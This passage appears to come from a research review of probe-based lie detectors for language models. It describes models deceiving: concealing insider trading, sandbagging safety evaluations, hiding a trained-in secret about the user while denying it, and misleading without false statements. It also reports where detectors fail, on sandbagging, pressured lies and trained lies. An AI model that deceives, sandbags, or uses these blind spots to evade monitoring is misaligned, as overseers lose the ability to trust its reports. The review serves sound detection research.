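- *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, when models generate answers normally, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness as well as probes do, or better.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used the model's output. The AUROC rose by at most 0.004 on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.
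- Kazei found that activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best predictor based on the prompt alone.

The comparison matters because a direction computed from labelled answers can pick up differences in wording between right and wrong answers, while the model's own probabilities don't use the labels. However, wording doesn't always explain a probe's advantage. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* ruled out clues in the wording of a puzzle about an ant moving on a grid, and still found that a probe did better than the model's own verdict on short paths, scoring 0.70 against 0.59.

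These results limit the use of probes for detecting honest mistakes more than for detecting lies. When a model is wrong, its activations may contain no better answer. A lying model gives the correct answer in other circumstances, so the information must be available somewhere. Some researchers had reasoned in the opposite direction, concluding that a model is lying whenever its output disagrees with a probe. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) questioned this early on by asking what else could cause such disagreements.

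### Training a probe on the intention to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than false statements. They took true facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and presented each one twice, once as the reply of a model told to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once as the reply of a model told to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens, so that "The blue whale is the" could still lead to a truth or a falsehood. The probe is applied to the same words in both versions, and only the instruction before them differs.

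The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The tests included an AI agent that conceals insider trading, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging), and characters with a reason to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. The probe therefore transferred well from its training data, which consisted of unfinished sentences about subjects such as whales.

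The figures for false alarms are less reliable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each reply's average score. After they corrected it, detection in the role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

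The probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and later work found that similar probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play. This makes sense if the probe partly learned to recognise pretending, since following the deceptive instruction involves both deceiving and pretending. How well the design works may also depend on the model. When Bajwa and Poesio used it on a much smaller Llama model, none of their probes was very accurate on the role-playing test.

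### Which lies the probes miss

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Some came from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The benchmark credits a model with a belief only if it answers related questions consistently, which separates dishonesty from ignorance.

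Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or giving in to pressure, and trained a probe on each. The table compares the original probe with the specialised probe that did best on each dataset.

| Kind of deception | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing itself in a "convincing game" | 0.984 | 0.985 |
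| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The original probe was nearly perfect when the model had been told to lie, but it did no better than guessing on sandbagging and worse than guessing when the model lied under pressure. The specialised results somewhat overstate how well those probes work, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe after seeing the test scores. The single probe they chose in advance averaged 0.721 across the datasets, compared with 0.689 for the original.

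A probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 in nine of the ten cases, so the activations distinguish deceptive from honest replies within a dataset. As with harmful requests, probes are less reliable when tested on a different kind of data.

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 percent. The probes are built from statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected to study truth, but what a probe learns depends mostly on how the instruction describes deception.

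Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers further kinds of lie. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), these include a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intent, and a model choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues cite the benchmark's finding that existing detectors performed close to chance in many settings.

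Some of these misses may be errors in the labels rather than the detectors, since a reply labelled as a lie may be true if the answer key is wrong. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated checker on the samples in which Llama 3.3 70B chose an answer under pressure. The checker disagreed with the answer key in 34 percent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest.

### Lies learned in training

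In most of these tests, a prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Safety researchers worry more about a model that acquires a goal in training and hides it. Developers can imitate this by training a model to keep a secret, but its false statements are lies only if it knows the secret. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence automatically.

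Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that mention their secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form. If the user asks what gender it thinks they are, it reasons that it knows, then replies that it has no information. The model also used the belief in situations not covered in its training, which suggests that it had learned more than a fixed response.

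They compared three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second uses the model's activation at its answer to "Did you lie?" The third looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy for lies the models were prompted to tell and for lies they had learned in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies identified as lies and the share of honest replies identified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

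| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The first probe still tends to score lies above honest replies (AUROC 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer falls between them.

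Cooney and colleagues also gave the secret about gender to an ordinary model in its prompt. The first probe's balanced accuracy was again 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, which suggests that training did weaken that one. This lie also differs from the facts in the probes' training data, because it is about what the model knows rather than the outside world.

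A language model that read the written reasoning detected the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage in this comparison, since Cooney and colleagues had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the secret. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may help as one tool among several. Across 31 models, detection of prompted lies improved with general ability, so the signal may become easier to read as models advance.

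### Truth probes against deception probes

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared probes trained on truth with probes trained on deception. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist asked whether the Moon landing was staged. A probe can separate these answers just by recognising which character the prompt describes. In a stricter version, both the true and the false answer therefore follow the conspiracy theorist's prompt.

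Another test separates truth from instruction-following. The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
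| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Once both answers had the same prompt, the truth probe in chat format did better than all three deception probes in the table. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell below 0.5, probably because it had learned to detect the instruction. So a probe for the proxy concept can do better than a probe for the target concept if the target's training data contain a stronger accidental clue.

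The truth probe also relied on an accidental clue, which was whether an answer obeyed the instructions. Its AUROC of 0.105 on the obedience test means it ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful about nine times in ten. Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe by adding training questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, with the true answer still labelled as true. The new probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since its training data resemble the test, but its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is a real improvement. Other clues remain to be found. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

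It is debatable whether playing a conspiracy theorist is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, because a false claim can harm the user whatever the reason for it. Under this definition, a detector should flag role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead counted it as a false alarm when their probe flagged harmless role-play. A truth probe suits the broader definition well but is a poor choice for a developer who wants to find only deception.

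### Misleading without a false statement

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) challenges the assumption that deception and lying are the same thing. Berger tested three open models, and some reliably deceived by making statements that were misleading but not false. Even a probe that detected every falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

Current benchmarks would rarely reveal this weakness. Shi and colleagues found that all 50 deception benchmarks they examined test fabricated claims. Only nine test whether a model omits something important, and three touch on true statements that mislead. High scores are therefore mostly evidence about false statements, the part of deception where truth works best as a proxy.

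### Truth as a proxy for deception and for refusal

Truth is a better proxy for deception than for refusal when the deception is a lie. A model that lies has to say something it represents as false, so a probe that reads this representation detects one part of the lie. The success of truth probes on the role-played falsehoods supports this, as long as the training data separate truth from obedience. But in the chat models that Ying and colleagues studied, probes trained on other kinds of truth did only slightly better than guessing on sycophantic lies.

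"I can't help with that" is a refusal whether it is true or false, so findings about truth can apply to refusal only by analogy. For example, if a model's truth direction survives post-training, its refusal direction may too. Du and colleagues tested this analogy and found that it mostly failed.

Deliberate deception resembles refusal more than it resembles truth in that the model itself decides whether to do it. Kazei argues that a model's activations must encode whether it will refuse, because the model makes that decision. By the same argument, they should also encode a decision to deceive. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. The activations need not encode the decision to deceive in one direction, or in the same way for sandbagging as for hiding a secret, and the results of Natarajan and colleagues suggest that they don't.

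The two extrapolations therefore need separate tests, because identical geometry for truth and refusal wouldn't show that a truth probe catches lies, and a probe that caught every lie wouldn't show how many directions refusal needs. Liars' Bench contains a case that involves all three concepts, in which a model tells a user with harmful intent that it doesn't know the answer. The reply is a refusal, and it is also a lie if the model does know. A refusal probe might flag the reply whether or not the model knows the answer, while a truth probe would have to detect a false statement about the model's own knowledge, which is very different from the statements about cities and chemical elements used to train it.
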